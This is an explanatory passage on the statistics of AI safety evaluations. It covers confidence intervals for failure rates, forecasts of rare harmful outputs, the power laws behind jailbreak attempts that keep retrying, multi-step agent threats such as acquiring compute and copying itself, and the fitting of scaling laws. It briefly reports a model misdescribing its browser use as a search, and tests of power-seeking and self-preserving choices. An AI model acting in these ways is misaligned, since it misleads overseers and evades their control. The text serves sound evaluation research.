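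A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, often one that treats all failure rates as equally likely, and updates it with the results. After k failures in n trials, that prior becomes a Beta(k+1, n−k+1) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. The simpler Agresti-Coull interval adds two passes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula.

The table compares these intervals for 100 independent trials, with negative lower limits raised to zero.

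| Interval | After no failures | Coverage if the true failure rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 0 | 63% |
| Wilson | 0 to 3.7% | 92% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 92% |
| Agresti-Coull | 0 to 4.6% | 98% |
| Exact | 0 to 3.6% | 98% |

The Wald interval does badly because a model with a 1% failure rate passes all 100 trials 37% of the time. A larger test doesn't help if failures are proportionally rarer. With 5,000 trials and a failure rate of one in 5,000, the chance of seeing no failures is again 37%. Whether there is enough data therefore depends on the number of failures and passes, not just the number of trials.

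### How much do the intervals differ in practice?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended the usual interval for tests with many questions and scores of finite variance. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that many newer tests are too small for it, because expert questions are expensive to write. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 sets of answers at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even on small tests, while exact intervals were wider than necessary.

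An average shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is modest, but coverage is worse at the extremes. The average barely reflects this because only 2% of accuracies drawn this way lie within one percentage point of 0 or 1, where many safety results fall. The design also favours the Bayesian method, whose intervals automatically have the right average coverage when the true accuracies come from the prior it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below Wald coverage.

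Few dispute the normal approximation for large benchmarks. If a model gets 65.5% of 5,000 separate questions right, the Wald and Wilson intervals both run from about 64.2% to 66.8%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works with thousands of questions. They still argue for switching because they consider the alternatives just as easy to use and no worse on large tests, so nobody has to decide how many questions are enough for the approximation.

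Later comparisons support the Wilson interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) found Wald coverage of 60% or less in some simulations with high accuracy and fewer than 50 observations. Wilson, Agresti-Coull and exact intervals did much better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested samples of 15 to 100 and also recommends Wilson for a single pass rate.

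Bootstrapping, another popular method, resamples the observed results many times and calculates the interval from the spread of the resampled averages. It doesn't assume a bell curve, but it can't produce a failure if the sample contains none, so when a model passes all 100 tests, it also gives an interval from 0 to 0. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a paper on evaluation software, warns that the simplest version can be biased when samples are small or skewed. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow and advises against using them with fewer than 100 observations.

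Arawjo found that when two models are tested on the same questions, the older Bonett-Price interval has better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose. Which good method to use still depends on the comparison, but none of these studies supports using the Wald interval for small tests.

### Related questions

Correlation between questions can affect the error bars far more than the choice between these formulas. Suppose a test has 100 questions in 10 groups of 10, such as 10 versions of each of 10 attacks, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation. Here that factor is 5.5, so the standard error is √5.5, or about 2.3, times as large. The 100 questions give about as much precision as 18 independent ones. If the model scores 80%, the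 margin of error rises from 7.8 to 18.4 percentage points.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this effect from the data. For every pair of questions in the same group, the formula multiplies their deviations from the average score and adds the product to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. With a ratio of 3.05, an ordinary "95%" interval would contain the true score only about 48% of the time, even if the average followed a bell curve.

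Clustered standard errors are reliable only with many groups, however many questions there are. Bowyer and colleagues found that these errors too gave poor coverage on small tests, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups worked at every size they tried. Anglin tested a simpler remedy that reduces the sample to its effective size and replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from a Student t distribution. In a simulation with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, an Agresti-Coull interval had 93.0% coverage with the first adjustment alone and 94.7% with both. With 10 groups, the multiplier is 2.26, so the margin in the example above becomes 21.2 points.

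No such formula works when every answer passes, because all the deviations are zero and so the clustered standard error is zero too. If the 10 versions of each attack always succeed or fail together, 100 passes are equivalent to only 10 independent trials, and the exact upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3.6% to 31%. Evaluators can't estimate this correlation from results with no failures, so they have to use other data, such as results from an earlier model that failed more often.

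Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for clustered and paired intervals, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The exact interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, whereas the Wald interval's upper limit is 2.4%. Both intervals describe the rate per prompt, but users face the rate per response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so if a prompt counted whenever at least one response was harmful, the observed rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

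A flawed AI judge creates an error that adding test questions cannot reduce. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, a longer test produces a narrower interval around the wrong rate. Arawjo found that high agreement between AI and human judges did not eliminate false findings, even on pass-or-fail scores. The recommended remedy is to have people label a random subset of the answers, use those labels to estimate and correct the judge's bias, and include the correction's uncertainty in the interval.

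### Which accuracy does the interval describe?

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this question, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's expected score on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is its expected score on all similar questions.

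The difference can be large. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance from randomness in the answers is 1/6. For a test of 200 questions with one answer each, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 3.5 for generalised accuracy. With ten answers per question, the standard errors are 0.9 and 2.2. Sampling enough answers can remove the error from randomness in the answers, but the error from the choice of questions remains.

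The usual interval is therefore too wide for benchmark accuracy and about right for generalised accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the guidance, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Generalised accuracy still covers only questions like those in the test. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

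Keller and colleagues also tested generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty together, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did, but they require further assumptions. The standard version assumes that question difficulties are normally distributed on the log-odds scale.

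*HiBayES*, a similar framework from the UK AI Security Institute (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), uses Bayesian models that group questions into topics and topics into domains, with normally distributed variation at each level. Luettgau and colleagues object that Miller's methods assume normally distributed data. This overstates the problem, because the Wald interval requires only the average to be approximately normal. Their point about small samples is sound, though, and they show that the definition of an overall score can matter more than its error bar. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Its overall score is 78% if the questions are pooled, but about 66% if the two domains are weighted equally.

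Models of this kind pool information across categories, which helps when each category has few results but can hide an unusual category. Suppose results elsewhere suggest failure rates near 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and the AI system then fails 5 of 20 prompts in a new category. Under the normal assumption, the most probable failure rate for that category is only about 3%. Replacing the normal with a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale raises that rate to about 19%. A full analysis would be less extreme, because it would also use the new category to re-estimate how much categories vary. Even so, evaluators who use these models to look for a dangerous exception should repeat the analysis with a heavier-tailed distribution.

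### Costs, times and damage

If a measure has no upper limit, however, a few cases can dominate its average. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' token use, and hence their cost, had a long right tail across problems. It also found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites variation of up to 30 times between runs of the same task. Both results are reasons to check the tail before averaging, though neither establishes a power law.

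Suppose the cost of a task follows a power law with a minimum of $1 and a tail index of 1.1. The mean is 1.1/0.1, or $11. In a sample of 100 tasks, there is a 53% chance that none costs more than $100. When that happens, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval for the mean is typically near $6 and almost never reaches $11. The interval therefore misses the true mean more than half the time, instead of 5% of the time, and nearly always by being too low.

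Collecting 10,000 tasks does not solve the problem. About two-thirds of such samples contain no task above $10,000, and in those the interval typically ends near $8. Because the variance is infinite, the sample standard error does not estimate any fixed quantity. If the tail index is above 2, the interval becomes accurate as the sample grows, but the sample may need to be very large.

A median avoids the difficulty. For 100 independent costs from any continuous distribution, the interval from the 40th smallest to the 61st smallest contains the true median 96% of the time. But the median, $1.88 in this example, is almost no help in estimating the total bill. A trimmed mean that discards the cheapest 5% and the most expensive 5% of tasks estimates $2.86, but it leaves out most of what a budget has to cover, because the most expensive 5% account for 76% of all spending.

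Median-of-means is a compromise in which the evaluator divides the results into random blocks, averages each block, and reports the median of those averages. If the variance is finite, this estimates the mean with fewer large errors than an ordinary average. When the tail is very heavy and the blocks are small, it usually estimates the mean poorly. In the example above, roughly nine in ten blocks of ten tasks have an average below $11, so the reported figure is almost always too low.

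Evaluators can also cap each run's cost or report the share of runs that exceed a fixed budget. Both measures are bounded, and evaluators can compute a Wilson or exact interval for the share. Neither measure shows how far the worst runs exceed the limit. This matters most when the quantity is harm rather than money, which the later section on catastrophic risk discusses.

### Which published claims would change?

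Claims that a model produced no harmful outputs would change most. No failures in 520 independent trials, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, gives a one-sided upper limit of 0.57%. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still produce no failures in such a test 59% of the time. That result is 14 times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A test with no failures can therefore support claims about fairly common failures, but claims about much rarer ones need the methods in the next section.

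A conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold could change if the test is small or its questions are related. If the threshold is 25% and a model solves 15 of 100 tasks, the Wald interval ends at 22%, which appears to put the model below the threshold. If the tasks are grouped and correlated as in the earlier example, the interval ends above 30%.

Many claims that one model is safer than another would also become inconclusive. Kaur estimates that a one-sided test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, the chance would be only 23%. Miller recommends analysing the difference between two models' scores on each question, which can strengthen some comparisons by removing the variation in difficulty that the scores share. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the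 variance of the estimated difference.

Large differences on tests with thousands of separate questions would still hold if the normality assumption failed. So would the claim that a model can fail in a particular way, because one reproducible example proves it. Someone would have to check the tail of the distribution to know whether the intervals around reported average costs or losses are right.

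Often nobody outside the company can make these corrections. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one harmful-response rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the disclosures gave enough information to estimate how strongly the results were related.

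## Can tests rule out failures too rare to observe?

A developer might test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. If the model passes every test, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.3%, which still allows three million failures in a billion queries. To make a stronger claim, the developer has to extrapolate to queries more dangerous than any in the test, which requires assuming a shape for a tail that nobody has observed.

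### Forecasting the most dangerous query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mainly at Anthropic, estimates each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than a pass or a fail. A query that the model refuses a thousand times in a row may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. If a few test queries come that close to eliciting the behaviour, a larger set probably contains some that come closer.

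The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of 10^−10 becomes −3.1, 1% becomes −1.5, 50% becomes 0.4 and 99% becomes 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so a line drawn through the scores never gives a probability above 1.

The reason for drawing a line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem concerns the largest of n independent draws. If that maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as n grows, the distribution must be one of three types. Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet type, and many quantities with an upper limit lead to the Weibull type. The Gumbel type covers a wide range in between, including the normal, logistic, exponential and log-normal distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel type. The Gumbel's own tail is exponential,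 so the share S of queries that score above a high level ψ should follow

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, −(ln n + b)/a.

In practice, the forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every test query and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of test queries that score at least as high.
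3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of those shares by least squares.
4. Extend the line to 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the line passes through an elicitation probability of 10^−10 for one query in 100 and 10^−8 for one in 1,000. On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which is 0.8 here. The forecast is then 10^−6.4 for one query in 10,000 and 10^−2.1, or about 0.8%, for one in a billion.

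Jones and colleagues use the same line to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries, the share of queries with a probability above a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when each query gets one answer. That last chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to elicit the behaviour. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of eliciting it.

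They tested the method on machine-written requests for hazardous information, with up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics. Most forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among a further 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer rather than of any harmful answer. For comparison, they also fitted a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the scores. The errors in the table are in orders of magnitude.

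| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Normal curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest elicitation probability, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a threshold, average error | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, average error from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

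An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, so even the better method gives only a rough figure. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude in a smaller check on 10,000 queries, where the researchers sampled complete answers. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The line was more accurate on single questions, but the two methods were about equally accurate on averages and other summaries over ten questions.

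### Why the normal curve was falsely reassuring

If the scores have an exponential tail, a normal curve underestimates how often extreme scores occur. Suppose the scores follow a logistic distribution, and an analyst fits a normal curve with the correct mean and standard deviation. One query in 100,000 scores at least 6.35 standard deviations above the mean, but the fitted curve puts this threshold at 4.26. The analyst would therefore underestimate how dangerous the worst query in a large deployment is.

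The same mistake has a far larger effect on forecasts of frequency. Under the fitted normal curve, a score of 6.35 standard deviations occurs once in 9 billion queries instead of once in 100,000, so the two methods differ much more in the third row of the table than in the first.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curve's shape, however, because the two methods also use different data. The mean and standard deviation depend mostly on ordinary queries, while the line uses only the ten most dangerous. A fairer test of normality would fit a normal tail to the same ten scores. Normal scores also belong to the Gumbel type, so the line's success isn't evidence against normality. The result does show that ordinary queries predict extreme ones poorly.

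### Where the straight line fails

The line can overestimate or underestimate the risk, depending on the true tail. The table shows the results for a line that passes exactly through the levels that one query in 100 and one in 1,000 exceed.

| True distribution of scores | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Line's forecast for 1 in 100,000 | True level for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
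| Logistic | 4.6 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4.5 | 10.2 | 21.6 | 47.9 |

The line slightly overestimates the danger if the scores are normal, and badly underestimates it if they have a power-law tail. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution by analogy with how a model's prediction error falls during training. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't establish that the tail is straight or that a thousand queries reach far enough into it.

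The slope is also uncertain because it is estimated from only ten points. By the rule given earlier for the Hill estimator, its standard error is at least about a third of its value. In the example above, changing the slope by that much in either direction moves the one-in-a-billion forecast from 0.8% to as low as 0.06% or as high as 4%. The published method does not include this range in its forecasts.

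A rare kind of prompt can cause a much larger error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. If the dangerous prompts have little in common with the rest, no curve fitted to the test scores can predict them.

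Schwarzer and Niekum separate the error caused by a missing kind of query from two others, which come from the curvature of the tail and the random ranks of the highest scores. A missing kind of query biases the forecast downwards, whereas with ten points the random ranks bias it upwards on average.

On real prompts, the line underestimated the worst case for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low, perhaps because they had generated all the queries on a topic from a single instruction, which probably made the queries more alike than real prompts are.

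### Training a model to fit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy changes the model rather than the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small test set and a large "deployment" set. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would reduce forecast error by raising a score.

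When a small language model was trained with this safeguard not to reveal a password, the squared forecast error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, and the worst-case risk fell too. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the error fell by a factor of 14, about as much as with ordinary training to avoid the traps. A gentler version of the method reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

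Training against a risk score can make that score less trustworthy, as described in the section on optimising flawed rewards. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password after that. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of two larger models. The original leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

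The method also needs training sets with as many inputs as the model would receive in deployment, and the researchers tested it only on new examples of the kinds they had trained on. It can straighten the tail for a rare attack that developers have already sampled, but there is no evidence that it helps with attacks they haven't sampled.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying?

The danger discussed so far comes from the queries most likely to work, but when an attacker tries each harmful prompt repeatedly, the number that still fail depends on the prompts least likely to work.

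If each attempt at a prompt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1−p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But experiments on groups of prompts had found that the share of prompts with no successful attempt shrinks much more slowly, as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to variation in p between prompts.

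Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that k attempts all fail is

∫ (1−p)^k dp = 1/(k+1),

which is 1% after 100 attempts and 0.1% after 1,000. If every prompt instead had p = 0.5, the chance after 100 attempts would be about 10^−30. Easy prompts fall almost at once, so the average soon depends on the hardest ones. After 100 attempts, more than 99% of the surviving prompts have p below 5%.

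Let p be the chance that a single attempt breaks a given prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of prompts still unbroken after k attempts eventually falls as k^(−b). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. If p is spread evenly near zero, b = 1. If b = ½, more prompts have p near zero, and halving the unbroken share takes four times as many attempts.

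They describe such distributions of p as heavy-tailed, although p is bounded. The average number of attempts a prompt needs, 1/p, has a power-law tail with index b. When p is evenly spread, b is 1, so the mean number of attempts across prompts is infinite.

The pattern appeared in several leading models of the time when they were tested on 159 harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, was an exception, as its share of unbroken prompts fell faster than any power law. Attackers broke every prompt on this model within their budget, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the decline.

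Ignoring variation between prompts overstates the risk. Suppose the average success rate is 1% per attempt. If all prompts are alike, 100 attempts on each will break about 63% of them. If one prompt in 100 always works and the others never do, 100 attempts on each will break only 1%.

Schaeffer and colleagues also forecast the power law by fitting a curve to the success rates of individual prompts. On simulated data, this reduced the relative error in the exponent about tenfold compared with extending the overall trend. But the method must still assume the curve's shape at rates too small to measure. With 1,000 attempts per prompt, success rates of 10^−4 and 10^−8 both usually produce no successes.

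### Making rare failures common enough to count

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by making failures more common in the test than in normal use. Suppose one input in a million causes a failure. An evaluator can sample from a different distribution in which such inputs are 100,000 times as common, then weight each failure by 1/100,000. The estimate is correct on average, provided the evaluator can find the dangerous inputs and knows how likely they were in the original distribution.

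*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this approach with methods that extrapolate from a model's internal state. The methods had to estimate how often each of three very small language models would pick a particular token as its first choice after a random input. Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

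One method assumed that the gap between the target token's output score and the highest score was normally distributed, and used a fitted normal curve to calculate how often the gap would close. This barely beat giving the same answer for every token. Another method split the model's final activations (the internal numbers from which it computes its output) into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part to make about 4 billion artificial samples. This assumes the two parts are independent, which uncorrelated parts are if the activations are jointly normal, but not in general. The second method did better than the normal fit, and importance sampling did better still.

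That ranking has not held up fully. Importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero because it found no input that produced the target. Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not normally know, to correct each method's estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using a measure that can score a zero directly.

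Their method assumes a Student t distribution for each coordinate of the activations. When they replaced it with a normal distribution during tuning, the error measure was typically about five times as high, which is direct evidence that a heavier tail improves this kind of estimate. Their method was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the method with the artificial samples did better when underestimates counted for much more, because it tends to overestimate rare probabilities. Some of the Student t method's worst underestimates came from tails that still did not match the real activations.

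Wu and Hilton give a further argument for looking inside the model. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Importance sampling would have the same difficulty finding a well-hidden trigger for a dangerous behaviour.

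Parulekar and Liu's method is one of several that reach rare events in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each stage, the evaluator keeps the samples closest to failure and generates new ones near them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea without access to a model's internals. The paper estimates how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long answers, and tests ten of them for endlessly repetitive ones. Some estimates needed only 200 evaluations.

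Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from normally distributed random numbers, which they turn into text using a separate language model's vocabulary. The normal distribution is part of the test's definition, so it can't be false in the way a fitted curve can, but the resulting probabilities apply only to these artificial prompts. Eshra and colleagues say that the results do not estimate how often the behaviours occur in real use. The probabilities also change when a different language model supplies the vocabulary.

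Other recent methods estimate the probability of rare outcomes in the text a model generates. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate answers in stages and devote more computation to partial answers that seem likely to fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of harm for individual queries and uses these estimates to predict the highest probability in a new set. If a share F of queries have a harm probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. The test set was 30% of a collection of 7,725 queries and the other 70% stood in for deployment, so the forecast covered a set only slightly more than twice the size of the test set. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts methods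 from statistical physics, describes the field as still in its infancy.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make the test resemble real use as closely as possible. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. Automated graders count the replies that show any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the observed rate as their forecast, without fitting a curve to the tail.

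OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) forecasts how often a new model will misbehave. Across several releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. Those forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rates in only 11 of 20 categories overall, but in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

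Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, so it was not an error about tails. They calculate that without those differences their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

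The method can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a behaviour would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

### Dangerous tasks with several steps

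Before an AI agent can cause serious harm, it may need to complete a series of steps, such as acquiring computing resources and then copying itself to them. Evaluators can test each step separately by starting the agent with the earlier steps already done. If the agent fails every time, the strength of this evidence for safety depends on what happens after a failure in real use.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails all ten tests at each of four steps. If its true success rate were 8.8% at every step, it would fail all 40 tests 2.5% of the time, so the record can't rule out that rate with 97.5% confidence. At that rate, the chance of passing all four steps in a row is about 0.006%.

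If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record shows, at the same confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, counting each try at a step as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports that 1% limit for only ten attempts. An agent that kept its progress and had an 8.8% chance of success on each attempt would be almost certain to finish within 169.

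These guarantees don't assume a normal curve or any other distribution of risk across tasks, but they do assume that the agent's chance of success at each step in real use is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. The tests can't show whether this holds. An agent that learns from its failures or can skip a step would violate the assumption.

Hidden differences between attempts at a task can violate the assumption that its steps succeed independently, even if the average success rate for each step is correct. Suppose that in 1% of attempts the agent has a tool that lets it complete every step, and that it fails every step without the tool. Each step then succeeds 1% of the time in tests. Multiplying the rates for two steps gives 0.01%, but the true chance of completing both is 1%.

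### How far beyond the test can a forecast reach?

There is evidence that, for queries of one kind, a test of 1,000 can give a rough forecast for 100,000. Jones and colleagues' longest forecasts were for about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, twice as far on a logarithmic scale, although they suggest that reaching billions would take only slightly more extrapolation. The WildChat results suggest that even short-range forecasts can be too low for the mixed prompts that real users send.

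Developers can check their forecasts for errors before release. They can forecast results for a large set of queries from many small samples of it, and count how often the forecasts are too low. They can refit the line to the top 20 or 50 scores and see whether the slope changes steadily, which indicates a curved tail. They can also leave one kind of query out of the fit and check whether the line predicts its scores. In a similar test on the password prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum fit the line only to the mildest kind, and the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

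Real use provides a stronger test. If a forecast is right, there is about a 1% chance that any of the first n queries will exceed the level forecast for one query in 100n. In the example above, the level forecast for one query in a billion was an elicitation probability of 0.8%. Finding a query above that level among the first ten million would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low, or evidence of a higher level if the developer allows for uncertainty in the slope. A deployment without visible failures is much weaker evidence that the forecast is right, because monitors may miss failures and the most dangerous kind of query may not have arrived yet.

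All these checks treat new queries as random draws from the same source as the test queries. An attacker who learns from each refusal doesn't choose queries at random, and may soon find one that causes a failure, even if ordinary users would send it less than once in a billion queries. Developers therefore also need to search for such queries directly. A search that finds nothing doesn't give a failure rate, because it may have missed queries that cause failures.

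## Do scaling-law forecasts depend on the assumed noise?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Developers fit the formula to small training runs and extrapolate it to a run that is too expensive to repeat. Safety researchers use the same curves to estimate what a larger model will be able to do before anyone trains it. Regulators rely on a similar link between resources and performance when they set compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

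Most scaling laws predict a model's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Random error in the loss is small, so the tail of the error distribution has little effect on forecasts. The choice of optimiser and formula affects them much more. The shape of a tail does matter when forecasters convert loss into test scores.

### The formula and the standard fit

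The most widely used formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget C has to choose between a larger model and more data. Under this formula, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)).

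The standard fit has three steps:

1. For each run, take the residual r, the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed loss.
2. Add up a penalty on these residuals, usually the Huber loss with a threshold δ of 0.001.
3. Minimise the total from 4,500 different starting points, because the search can get stuck, and keep the best result.

The choice of penalty is also an assumption about noise. If the errors r are independent and their probability density is proportional to e^(−h(r)), the curve that minimises the sum of h(r) makes the data most probable. Squared error therefore corresponds to normal noise, and absolute error to Laplace noise. The Huber loss is r²/2 when |r| is at most δ and δ(|r| − δ/2) beyond that, so it corresponds to noise with a normal centre and exponential tails. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) wrote out this density in *Chinchilla Scaling*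 to compare fits by likelihood.

*Theoretical Foundations of Scaling Law in Familial Models* (2025) gives the usual reason for the choice, which is that training runs occasionally become unstable and squared error would let those runs distort the curve. Suppose ten runs should all have the same log loss, and nine do, but the tenth is too high. The table shows how far the tenth run moves the estimate.

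| Penalty | Assumed noise | Shift if the bad run is 0.1 too high | Shift if it is 0.5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Normal | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Huber, δ = 0.001 | Normal centre, exponential tails | 0.00011 | 0.00011 |
| Absolute error | Laplace | 0 | 0 |
| Student t likelihood, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 0.001 | Power-law tails | 0.000003 | 0.0000007 |

Under squared error, a run's influence on the estimate is proportional to its residual. The Huber loss caps that influence once the size of the residual reaches δ, as the derivative in *Error estimation and adaptive tuning for unregularized robust M-estimator* (2023) shows. The standard fit uses the Huber loss, so it already allows for outliers, and switching to a power-law tail would reduce the error by only another 0.0001 in this example.

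The cap is less effective when several bad runs lie at the same end of the range. Besiroglu and colleagues found five such runs in the data discussed below. All five used fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar budgets. Including them, for a total of 245 runs, raised the estimate of β from 0.37 to 0.45 and more than doubled its standard error. Their low ratio of tokens to parameters suggests that the formula fails for models trained on very little data, and no symmetric noise distribution would correct that.

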